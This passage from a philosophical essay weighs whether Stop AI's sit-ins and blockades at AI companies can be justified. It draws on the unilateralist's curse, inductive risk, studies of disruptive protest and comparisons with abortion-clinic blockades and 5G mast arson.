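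Imposing a risk that isn't negligible can also be acceptable, as when drivers endanger pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Most pedestrians gain from road transport, and traffic law limits what drivers may do to them. An AI company could similarly claim that everyone will gain from its products, but it would then have to explain why the gains are worth the risk to people who had no say and might prefer to do without them.

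### Lawbreaking or regulation?

The complaint about imposed risk is a good argument for regulation, because it shows that the companies owe the public a justification and that a government should demand one. Stuart Russell's call for rigorous safety guarantees follows naturally from it. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban doesn't, because an operator who must prove that a plant is safe may open it once he has done so.

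It gives weaker support to lawbreaking. Suppose a man keeps dozens of gas cylinders in his cellar, and his neighbour reports him to the council, which does nothing. He is wronging her, and she needn't prove that the cylinders will probably explode. She may shout at him in the street and take him to court. She might even be justified in blocking his driveway to shame the council into acting. But if she breaks in and starts moving the cylinders, she could set them off, so she would be endangering the whole street too.

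Being at risk herself does improve her position, because she has a complaint of her own and is no longer a passer-by interfering in someone else's affairs. This matters to a protester's claim that she is entitled to act, since AI companies might otherwise tell her that their work is none of her business. But everyone else in the street is also at risk, so they have a say too. Some of them may want the council to handle it, or may think that blocking the driveway will make the man more stubborn.

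A protester who accepts the principle about imposing risks also has to apply it to herself. If her sit-in might backfire, she is exposing 8 billion people to a danger without asking them. Increasing a 5% risk by a millionth of itself raises each person's chance of death by one in 20 million, which a regulator would call negligible. But if she dismisses the harm on that ground, she also has to dismiss the sit-in's equally small benefit to each person.

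### How much evidence is enough?

High stakes can also change how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

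Rudner's drug example fits the protester's case. A company should need very strong evidence to accept that an AI system is safe, because being wrong could be fatal, but much less evidence to accept that the system might be dangerous. If ignoring a real danger would be 999 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, anyone whose credence in the danger is above 0.1% should take the precaution.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that settling on a probability is itself a decision to accept something. Whoever is right, Jeffrey's distinction between estimating a probability and deciding how to act is useful to a protester. The size of the catastrophe can lower the credence at which she should act, but it gives her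 no reason to report 99% if her evidence supports less.

The precaution in that calculation also has to work, so to justify a blockade she must believe that blocking this door makes people safer. If she is wrong, she makes the catastrophe more likely, and her mistake may lead to as many deaths as success would prevent. If the stakes are equal, she should act only if her credence that the blockade helps is at least slightly above 50%, to account for the harm to the people it inconveniences. Huge stakes reduce the evidence she needs about the danger, but not the evidence she needs that the blockade helps.

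*Moral encroachment* is a more controversial idea, which Sarah Moss and other philosophers have defended. It holds that moral stakes affect whether a belief is justified, as well as whether to act on it. In a common example, a woman at a Washington club in 1995 handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He was hosting a dinner there, but most of the other Black men at the club were attendants, so the odds may have favoured her guess that he was one too. Defenders of moral encroachment say that she still needed better evidence than the odds to be justified in believing it, because the belief would wrong him if it was false. Critics reply that the stakes didn't change her evidence, and that the wrong lay in how she treated him.

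If moral encroachment is right, it could help a protester argue against people who casually believe that AI is safe, since others would be harmed if they were wrong. It also applies to what she believes about the people in the building. Kaufmyn's claim that technology executives *know* the danger accuses them of a grave wrong, and a protester should have strong evidence about a particular person before believing this of him. Some of the staff she keeps from their desks may be working on making AI safer.

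Wrongful disruption can also harm other people. A cleaner may lose a shift's pay, or a blocked street may delay an ambulance. Even at a single office, chaining a door shut could trap people inside during a fire, so protesters would need to be sure first that people could leave by other exits, even if they thought a fire was very unlikely.

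## What goes wrong when any one person can decide to act?

A blockade that goes wrong can also harm people who share the protester's cause. Before Stop AI's November sit-in at Anthropic, former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers spoke at a separate, lawful rally there. They could not call off the sit-in, but KTVU covered both events in one story, and IBTimes UK described the sit-in as an escalation of the same demonstrations. A reader who disliked the sit-in might well have held it against the people at the rally too.

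When any one of many people can do something that affects them all, it will happen too often, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. In a historical example, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, to start a plague of them. He imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

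### The arithmetic

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an act has a true value, which is positive if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows this value. Each of *N* people makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and acts if her estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be negative as positive.

Suppose the true value of acting is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 1 of the truth.

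1. A person acts wrongly if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time.
2. She therefore holds back about 84% of the time.
3. The chance that all *N* people hold back is 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>.
4. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one does | Most favourable estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
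| 5 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.87 |

The problem in this example arises even though nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. Only the most favourable estimate counts, and the more people make an estimate, the further the most favourable one tends to be above the truth. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

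The numbers depend on the errors being independent. If half the variance in everyone's errors came from a shared source, such as an article they had all read, the chance that at least one of ten people acts would fall from 82% to about 54%. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be the same for ten people as for one.

### Three remedies

The people involved can talk before anyone acts. If the five people in the table took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to about 3%. But people who could act don't always know about each other, and discussion doesn't always produce agreement, as it didn't for the two groups in the 2023 debate study.

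Someone who can't consult the others can adjust her own estimate. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the act is likely worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high her estimate should be before she acts, assuming that the true values of possible acts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. For the act worth −1, the threshold for four people reduces the chance that any of them goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. But it also means that nobody would do an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, instead of almost never.

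This kind of reasoning is harder than it looks. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to a group of scientists deciding separately whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist who favours publishing realises that her choice matters only if all the others stay silent, which suggests that they think publishing would be harmful. So she stays silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, she can learn nothing from their silence, and she may as well publish. With 15 scientists whose first impressions are right 75% of the time, one stable solution is for each scientist in favour to publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would then come out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their first impressions and about 2% if they took a majority vote.

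The remaining remedy is to let the group or an institution decide, whatever one privately thinks. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". The conciliatory view asks a person to change her credence, but this remedy lets her keep her estimate as long as she doesn't act on it alone. She might take part in a vote, imagine how a vote would go, or follow an existing law if the curse would disappear once everyone followed it. One of their examples is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

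If everyone obeyed the law against blocking doorways, no single enthusiast could involve the whole AI safety movement in a blockade. But legislators didn't write that law to decide which protests would be useful, so it would prevent good blockades too.

### How far should people conform?

All three remedies are ways of following what Bostrom and colleagues call the *principle of conformity*. When any one person could act for the common good, each should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the expected excess of action. They claim only a presumption in favour of this principle, and they discuss an apparent counterexample. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have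 stopped him.

They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that it might be right to include outsiders in the vote, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that other pressures may already discourage people from acting alone. Where those pressures are strong, the curse could do some good by offsetting them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, goes further. It lists people who did great good by defying others, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and argues that societies already punish dissent heavily. I don't think Tubman is a counterexample, because the model is about people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Slaveholders who opposed her didn't share her aim, so she had no reason to treat their opposition as evidence that she was wrong.

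The point about punishment does apply to AI protest. Anyone who blocks an AI company's door risks arrest, and Kaufmyn went to jail, so there may be too few blockades rather than too many. But the threat of jail deters people with good plans as well as people with bad ones, so it reduces the number of blockades without improving the plans behind those that remain.

### Does disruption harm the cause?

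The curse matters to protesters only if an ill-judged blockade can do real damage. Experiments show fairly consistently that disruptive protesters make *themselves* less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. They thought such actions were immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified less with the movement.

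*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of this research, also found that political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. The experiments found that such tactics lost it. The model of the curse assumes that people are as likely to underestimate the value of an act as to overestimate it. If activists generally overestimate the value of disruption, the harmful act is even more likely than the table suggests, and a vote among activists would do less to prevent it.

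However, disruption may help more moderate groups in the same movement, which sociologists call a positive *radical flank effect*. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this with 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, some participants read about a group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group's members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

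The violent tactics reduced support for the first group. But they raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and willingness to act on its behalf from 48.9 to 53.1, apparently because it looked less radical by comparison. Giving the first group more radical aims had no such effect. Simpson and colleagues caution that their method may favour this result, because participants read about one group straight after the other. They also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

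Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied Just Stop Oil's disruption of the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group. Public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But the study could not observe what would have happened without the protests, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

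Waging Nonviolence (2022), which favours disruptive protest, also cites the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect". Haines studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Such historical evidence can't easily show what caused what, since activists may turn radical because a moderate group is doing well.

The effect on the cause itself, rather than on any group, seems small and mixed. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both experiments, the blockade reduced support for the activists responsible. The British experiment asked more detailed questions, and there the blockade also increased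 concern about climate change and people's intention to act on it. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop.

The most realistic test used real news stories. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial that compared 2,573 people who had each read one of 100 articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 people who had read none. Reading an article increased support for three environmental policies by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, and reduced the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5%, from 54%. It had no measurable effect on concern about climate change. The researchers lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, but they don't know whether the effects of many articles add up or fade.

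This design partly answers an objection that James Ozden, a co-author of the Just Stop Oil study, makes in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. He argues that showing every participant a protest misses the main advantage of disruption, which is that many more people hear about the protest. Comparing readers with non-readers includes the effect of hearing about the protest at all, but it doesn't show how many fewer people a lawful march would have reached.

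People's stated opinions may also differ from their behaviour. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, let 1,907 British participants earn up to £2 by counting zeros, showed each a report of either a moderate or a radical climate protest, and asked whether they would give some of the money to a climate charity. Participants rated radical protests as less acceptable than moderate ones (42 against 58 out of 100) and less effective (34 against 45). Yet those who read about a radical protest gave 20.9% of their earnings and those who read about a moderate one gave 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

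None of these experiments is about AI, and the more encouraging results may not carry over, for two reasons. First, Nylund suggests that support for climate action may survive unpopular protests because people already regard climate change as urgent. Far fewer people have a settled view about extinction from AI, so a padlocked door may be one of the first things they associate with the idea. Second, public reactions depend on who is protesting. *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements* (De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, 2025), a Dutch experiment with 2,528 people, found that farmers received more support than climate activists for the same actions. Nobody knows whether the public would treat AI protesters more like the farmers or the activists.

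PauseAI might benefit from looking reasonable beside Stop AI, even though it rejects Stop AI's methods. But a sit-in is much milder than throwing stones at cars, so both the backlash and the benefit are probably smaller than in the climate experiment. The evidence gives a protester no good reason to expect one more sit-in to be disastrous, and little reason to be confident that it would help.

### Does the model fit a blockade?

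The model fits AI protest in one important way, because anyone who disagrees with a group can leave and act. PauseAI expelled members who wanted to break the law, but they founded another group and broke it anyway. The movement's tactics therefore depend partly on whoever is most optimistic about disruption.

In other ways the model fits protest poorly. It assumes that a single act settles the matter, while a sit-in is one small event among many. A blockade is also easy to reverse, and police had cleared Anthropic's doorway by mid-afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder for reversible acts, though people still waste effort undoing them, and some of the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake. Damage to a movement's reputation takes longer to undo than a blockade. But others who share the cause can respond, as both groups did when they condemned the attempted firebombing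 of Altman's home. Simpson and colleagues suspect that a moderate group gains more from a radical one if it publicly keeps its distance.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already control the problem in many areas. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Protest is an old activity, and police, courts, newspapers and rival groups provide similar safeguards.

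Also, a group usually decides on a blockade, not one person. This is a weaker check than it might be, since the members of Stop AI joined knowing that the group breaks the law. A vote among them leaves out everyone who stayed in PauseAI because they thought blockades were a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry about letting only those able to act vote, since some people may lack the ability because they decided long ago that the act was wrong.

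A protester should ask people who share her goals but have decided against blockades why they decided that. If nine of them think a sit-in would backfire, that is strong evidence that it would, but if they are staying away because they would lose their jobs or visas, their absence is not evidence about whether it would work.

She shouldn't give each of them a veto, though, because the person who most underrates an act would then decide whether it happens. Suppose an act is worth +1, the errors are the same as before, and any of five people can block it. The chance that somebody does is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. A movement that required unanimity would rarely do anything bold, including things that would have worked.

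The problem also arises in reverse, when any one person can stop others from acting. If a blockade could stop AI development, it would work as a veto, and the most pessimistic person would decide for everybody. Before using it, she would have to consider what it means that so many people with the same power hadn't. Real blockades are far less effective, so her veto is mostly symbolic. But a global pause, which both groups want at a minimum, would need the agreement of every country able to build advanced AI, so any one of them could spoil it.

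### AI developers

The curse is a more serious problem for the companies than for the protesters. Armstrong thinks it is strongest for tail risks (unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes), badly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. If one developer wrongly judges that a superintelligence is safe and builds it, there may be no later chance to catch the mistake. Five developers would be enough to reach the 58% in the table if their system really was harmful and their errors were independent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that in a race between countries or companies, even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome.

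Developers also have a reason to act that the simple model leaves out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it "benevolent preemption": a company that thinks its rivals are less careful concludes that the world is safer if it gets there first. The paper cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. One company may be right that it is the most careful, but they can't all be. If each believes it is, they all speed up, and the danger grows even though each is trying to reduce it.

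Competition can make cautious people take risks too, so the least cautious developer isn't the whole problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was what the opponent had done in the previous round, and falling behind also mattered. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't significantly predict their choices once these two factors were taken into account. A game is very different from a real company's decisions, but the result suggests that a company that corrected its own optimism might still cut corners if a rival did.

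That makes deferring to a group decision the most promising remedy, and the employees who signed the July letter asked for something similar when they called for international tools to pace AI research. The moratorium on microbiology research is an encouraging precedent, but the microbiologists who agreed to it weren't competing for trillions of dollars. It also matters who takes part, because a vote among the heads of the leading companies would exclude those who thought the work too dangerous to join and those who left, like Coxon. Bostrom and colleagues mention the argument that everyone affected should have a say, which in this case means all of humanity.

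A protester can fairly object that a company is subject to the unilateralist's curse if it decides by itself that its next model is safe enough, but the company can raise the same objection to her for deciding by herself that a blockade is wise.

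## Would the same rule excuse everyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe?

On 3 August 1991 Elizabeth Tilson and other protesters stood at both entrances of an abortion clinic in Wichita, Kansas, to keep patients out. They ignored requests to leave from the administrator and then from a police captain. At her trial Tilson admitted blocking the door and said she wanted to stop the killing of unborn babies. Like Wynd Kaufmyn outside OpenAI, she sincerely believed that lives depended on what she did, yet many people would excuse only one of the two women.

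The *symmetry objection* is that they can't do so on grounds of sincerity. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that anyone who sincerely believes something will cause mass death may break the law to stop it.
2. Stop AI's members believe this about advanced AI, so they may block the doors of AI companies.
3. Other people believe it, just as sincerely, about abortion, phone masts or delays to AI research.
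4. So those people may break the law too.
5. But some of them may not.
6. So the supposition is false, and Stop AI's members need something more than sincerity.

The argument leaves open whether AI protesters are mistaken, and even whether they may block a door. They can either accept that the permission extends to everyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe, or add a condition that they meet and the others don't.

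Judith O'Connor, a Missouri legislator, once tried to make a version of this rule law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Offers Defense to Abortion Protesters*, she sponsored a bill in 1985 that would have excused abortion protesters' misdemeanours at clinics if they believed they were saving someone from immediate death. The same principle would cover followers of any other cause who sincerely believed they were saving someone from immediate death.

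### Clinic blockades

Thousands of anti-abortion protesters came to Wichita in the summer of 1991. In KMUW's *Kansas' Abortion Past Could Foretell Its Future* (2018), Julie Burkhart, who worked at one of the city's clinics as a student, recalls a man who attached himself to the front gate with a U-lock.

Tilson's case went further in the courts than most. A city court fined her $1,000 and sentenced her to six months in jail. She appealed to a district court, where Judge Paul Clark let her call experts on when human life begins. The city didn't try to rebut them because it considered the question irrelevant. After a three-day trial without a jury, Clark ruled that she had trespassed but that necessity justified the trespass because she acted to save a human life.

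In June 1993 the Kansas Supreme Court rejected Clark's reasoning in *City of Wichita v. Tilson*. It held that a defendant who pleads necessity must be preventing a harm the law recognises, not one she considers a harm only on moral grounds. The US Supreme Court had made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), so preventing one could not count as preventing a legal harm, and Clark should not have admitted evidence about when life begins. The Kansas court cited twenty rulings from elsewhere that had refused the defence to clinic protesters. The only exception it found was by a city court in Rochester, New York, which had confined its decision to late abortions. It also agreed with a Pennsylvania court that had feared "utter chaos" if courts approved of everyone acting this way on personal beliefs, which is a version of the symmetry objection.

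The Kansas judges avoided the chaos by refusing to examine the belief at all. That can decide a trial, but not whether Tilson was morally justified. Their ruling relied on a constitutional right to abortion, which the US Supreme Court ended in 2022 when it overturned *Roe*, although nothing about embryos had changed. The ruling also covers AI only in part, because no constitution gives a company the right to build superintelligence. A North Dakota court that the Kansas judges quoted was stricter, refusing to let necessity justify a crime that "simply interferes with another person's right to lawful activity". That rule would also protect AI development, which is lawful.

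Tilson had a stronger case than Kaufmyn if we leave the law aside and judge each woman by her own beliefs. Tilson believed the deaths she feared were happening that week in that building, and that turning a patient away might prevent one. An AI protester fears deaths at an unknown date from a technology nobody has built yet, and hopes that blocking a door will indirectly make them less likely. Anyone who thinks sincerity excuses Kaufmyn should find it easier to excuse Tilson.

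A rule based on sincerity also wouldn't limit what protesters could do to prevent the catastrophe. Paul Hill, who killed a doctor and a volunteer at a Florida abortion clinic in 1994, wanted to plead necessity at his murder trial too, as the Mississippi judges noted in *Beverly McMillan v. City of Jackson, Mississippi* (1997).

### Phone masts

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts. Many of them believed that 5G, the newest kind of mobile network, caused Covid-19 or helped it spread. Vodafone reported that one of the damaged masts served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. Families often couldn't visit patients at the time and had to phone.

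The belief was false. Radio waves can't carry a virus, and Covid-19 spread quickly in places that had no 5G. But if the belief had been true, the masts would have been helping to kill thousands of people a week, and burning them to stop that would have done little harm by comparison. So the arsonists had an excellent case if we judge them only by their own beliefs.

### People who think delay kills

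The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) took the opposite view to Stop AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, claiming that any slowing of AI would cost lives because AI could prevent many common causes of death. He called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI would have averted them but was prevented from existing.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped to name the unilateralist's curse, gives a more careful version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

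His simplest model asks when launching superintelligence immediately would give people alive today a longer expected life than never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. With it, if all goes well, people would face the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
3. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
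4. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to about 33%. The model counts only people who are already alive. Someone who cares about future generations would be far less willing to accept the risk, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

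He also allows that delay is sometimes best. In a version of the model where safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and superintelligence could be launched at any time, his formula puts the best time to launch at the point when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% should therefore want to launch at once, someone at 60% should want to wait about 11 years, and someone at 99% about 16. Much of the disagreement between Stop AI and its opposites is again about the extinction estimate.

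A man whose daughter has an incurable disease might put the chance of extinction at 5% and think that superintelligence would soon cure her, along with nearly everyone else. In an earlier calculation, a sit-in removes a millionth of the risk and delays all the benefits of AI by an hour. At his estimate, the reduction in risk saves 400 expected lives. If the benefits include an end to most deaths, the delay leads to about 6,700 more deaths, even allowing for the 5% chance that AI kills everyone instead. Both effects of the sit-in are invented, but he has at least as much reason to believe in them as the protesters do. If sincere belief allows the protesters to chain OpenAI's door, it also allows him to chain the door of the room where they plan the sit-in.

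### Is it enough to be right?

An AI protester may answer that the arsonists were wrong and she is right. People often judge past lawbreakers this way. They admire those who helped enslaved people escape, because slavery was wrong, and the sincerity of some slave catchers doesn't change that. On this view the permission to break the law is fact-relative, meaning that only people whose beliefs are true have it. The protester could therefore be justified even though the arsonists were not.

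But nobody can apply this test when it is needed. Tilson would have claimed to pass it, and so would the man with the sick daughter. Someone following the rule "break the law only if you are right" will do exactly the same things as someone following "break the law only if you think you are right". Historians can use the truth to decide whom to praise, but a police officer in front of a padlocked door doesn't know it yet.

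Even historians may never be able to apply the test to AI protesters, because humanity's survival wouldn't show that their fears had been groundless.

### What an evidence test lets through

We could judge a prediction of catastrophe by its evidence rather than by whether it comes true, because we can examine the evidence beforehand. A protester could propose that such a prediction justifies lawbreaking only if outsiders can check the grounds for it and a substantial minority of the relevant experts accept it. Requiring a majority would rule out early warnings.

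The table applies this test to the beliefs discussed so far. The abortion figure comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 13% of the academic philosophers surveyed thought abortion in the first three months impermissible in ordinary circumstances.

| Belief | Can outsiders check it? | Expert support |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI might well kill everyone | Partly, through tests of existing systems and public arguments | About half of the AI researchers who answered the latest survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
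| Advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone | No | At most about 5% of AI researchers |
| 5G causes or spreads Covid-19 | Yes, and it is false | Almost none |
| Delaying AI costs many lives | The daily deaths, yes; the future cures, no | Many researchers and company heads expect large medical benefits |
| An embryo is a living human organism | Yes | Broad agreement among biologists |
| Abortion is the wrongful killing of a person | No observation could settle it | A minority of moral philosophers |

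The test works well for distinguishing AI protesters from people who burn phone masts. The protesters pass it if their estimate of the risk is modest, but not if they adopt Stop AI's 99%. So a protester who relies on evidence to set herself apart from the arsonists has to give up the 99% figure.

The test is much less useful against Tilson, because the dispute was about values rather than facts, and expert testimony can't establish whose values are better. Her experts testified that life begins at conception, but few people who support abortion rights deny that an embryo is alive. They deny that it has the same moral claims as a born child, or that a woman must carry it even if it does. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals described a similar group of clinic protesters in 1993 as having weighed their own values against the constitutionally protected values of others.

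Someone who wants to exclude Tilson could also demand expert support for her moral view. But if the one in eight philosophers who share it count as a substantial minority, she passes, and if they don't, the test starts to look like a majority vote on ethics. Many philosophers also doubt that there are experts on moral questions the way there are in medicine. If they are right, nobody's moral view could pass.

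An AI protester might reply that her case is different because her dispute is factual. It is mostly factual, but she also has to assume that people may not impose a risk of extinction for the sake of great benefits. Bostrom's 97% threshold shows how much depends on such moral assumptions, since two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to launch if only one of them counted future generations.

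The test can't exclude the man with the sick daughter either, because the people who warn about AI are often the same people who promise cures. Dario Amodei signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and Bostrom cites an essay by Amodei as a source for what superintelligence might do for medicine.

It is also unclear who should apply the test. Judge Clark applied something like it in Wichita, but he heard only one side because the city declined to argue the point. Protesters who test themselves will tend to be generous about what counts as substantial. An official panel would be fairer, but the UN's panel on AI has not given a probability, and no panel assesses whether abortion is wrong. The evidence test works best as a minimum standard. Anyone whose belief fails it, as the arsonists' did, should not act on that belief, but passing it is not enough to permit breaking the law.

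### A limit on means

Society could instead ignore what protesters believe and look only at what they do. Many philosophers start from the account of the American political philosopher John Rawls, who required civil disobedience to be public, non-violent and conscientious. On his account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007), protesters show their fidelity to the rule of law by being willing to accept the legal consequences. A test based on means would allow only this kind of lawbreaking, whatever the cause.

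Police, journalists and passers-by can apply the rule without knowing anything about AI or embryos. It excludes Hill because he killed people, and the arsonists because they worked in secret and destroyed equipment that others relied on. It would not exclude a believer in the 5G theory who sat down under a mast in daylight and waited for the police.

Stop AI's sit-ins mostly satisfy the rule as well. Its members block doors openly and without violence, and Kaufmyn went to jail. The group's hope of winning with the necessity defence and then blocking offices without legal trouble is harder to reconcile with the rule. Success would remove the penalty that discourages everyone, including Stop AI, from blocking doors over every grievance.

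The test also has to cover the effect on the people being blocked. A woman whom protesters turn away from a clinic may lose her chance of a legal abortion, while an engineer who can't reach his desk loses a morning's work. Both blockades are open and non-violent, so requiring openness and non-violence misses an important difference between them. One way to capture it is to ask whether protesters are trying to persuade others to stop something or to prevent them from doing it. Someone who sits in a doorway for an hour to make a point leaves the decision with the public, but someone who means to keep the door shut is making that decision herself.

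Tilson was trying to prevent abortions, so she would fail this stricter test. Stop AI would fail if it means to halt AI development with barricades, as its proposal suggests, but would pass if it only wants to draw attention, as its organiser wrote in 2024.

A test that admits every cause will also admit opposing ones. During the Wichita blockades, an abortion-rights group called the Feminist Majority planned to mobilise large numbers of supporters against the blockaders in whichever city they chose next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kansas Protesters Defy Court, Block Abortion Clinic*. A spokesman for the blockade feared that the group's arrival in Wichita would set off a violent confrontation. Even peaceful crowds may become violent when they compete for the same doorway. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that if many groups with an equally good case for disobedience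 all act on it, respect for the law may break down, so they should coordinate to limit the total amount of disobedience. Stop AI and the man with the sick daughter are unlikely to coordinate in this way.

Outsiders can tolerate a sit-in without deciding whether the protester is right, but only because it does little harm. She may find it absurd that the fate of 8 billion people entitles her to no more than that. If she claimed she could do more damage because her cause is bigger, though, somebody would have to judge whether it really is, since Hill also thought his cause was big enough.

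### A right for everyone

Two philosophers have defended the symmetry on principle. David Lefkowitz (2007), in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, argues that citizens of a liberal democracy have a moral right to what he calls public disobedience. Their duty is either to obey the law or to disobey it publicly. Pizzato (2018), in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*, sets out the argument in detail, and it goes roughly like this:

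1. People need collective arrangements, such as a legal system, to protect one another's basic rights.
2. They disagree reasonably about how to design these arrangements, and a democratic vote respects them because it gives each person's judgement equal weight.
3. But the result of a vote depends partly on luck, such as who had the money and time to persuade others before the decision.
4. Letting the losers continue the argument through public disobedience reduces the influence of luck, so a fair system would include a right to it.

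The protester must sincerely believe in her cause, and her aim must be compatible with everyone's individual rights, but it doesn't have to be correct. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), bases the moral right to civil disobedience instead on freedom of expression and conscience, so people on the winning side of a vote have it as well as those on the losing side. She has applied this to abortion, arguing that both its defenders and its opponents have a moral right to express their convictions through civil disobedience.

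People can have a right to do something foolish or wrong, such as voting for a terrible candidate. So if Tilson and Kaufmyn both had a right of this kind, it would limit what the state may do to them, but it wouldn't show that either woman's blockade was a good idea. Lefkowitz and Brownlee also disagree about those limits. Lefkowitz argued in *In Defense of Penalizing (but Not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* (2018) that the state may impose a penalty as long as it doesn't condemn the protester. Brownlee replies that a burden heavy enough to be a real sacrifice will feel like punishment to the person who bears it. She thinks judges who have to punish civil disobedience should apologise.

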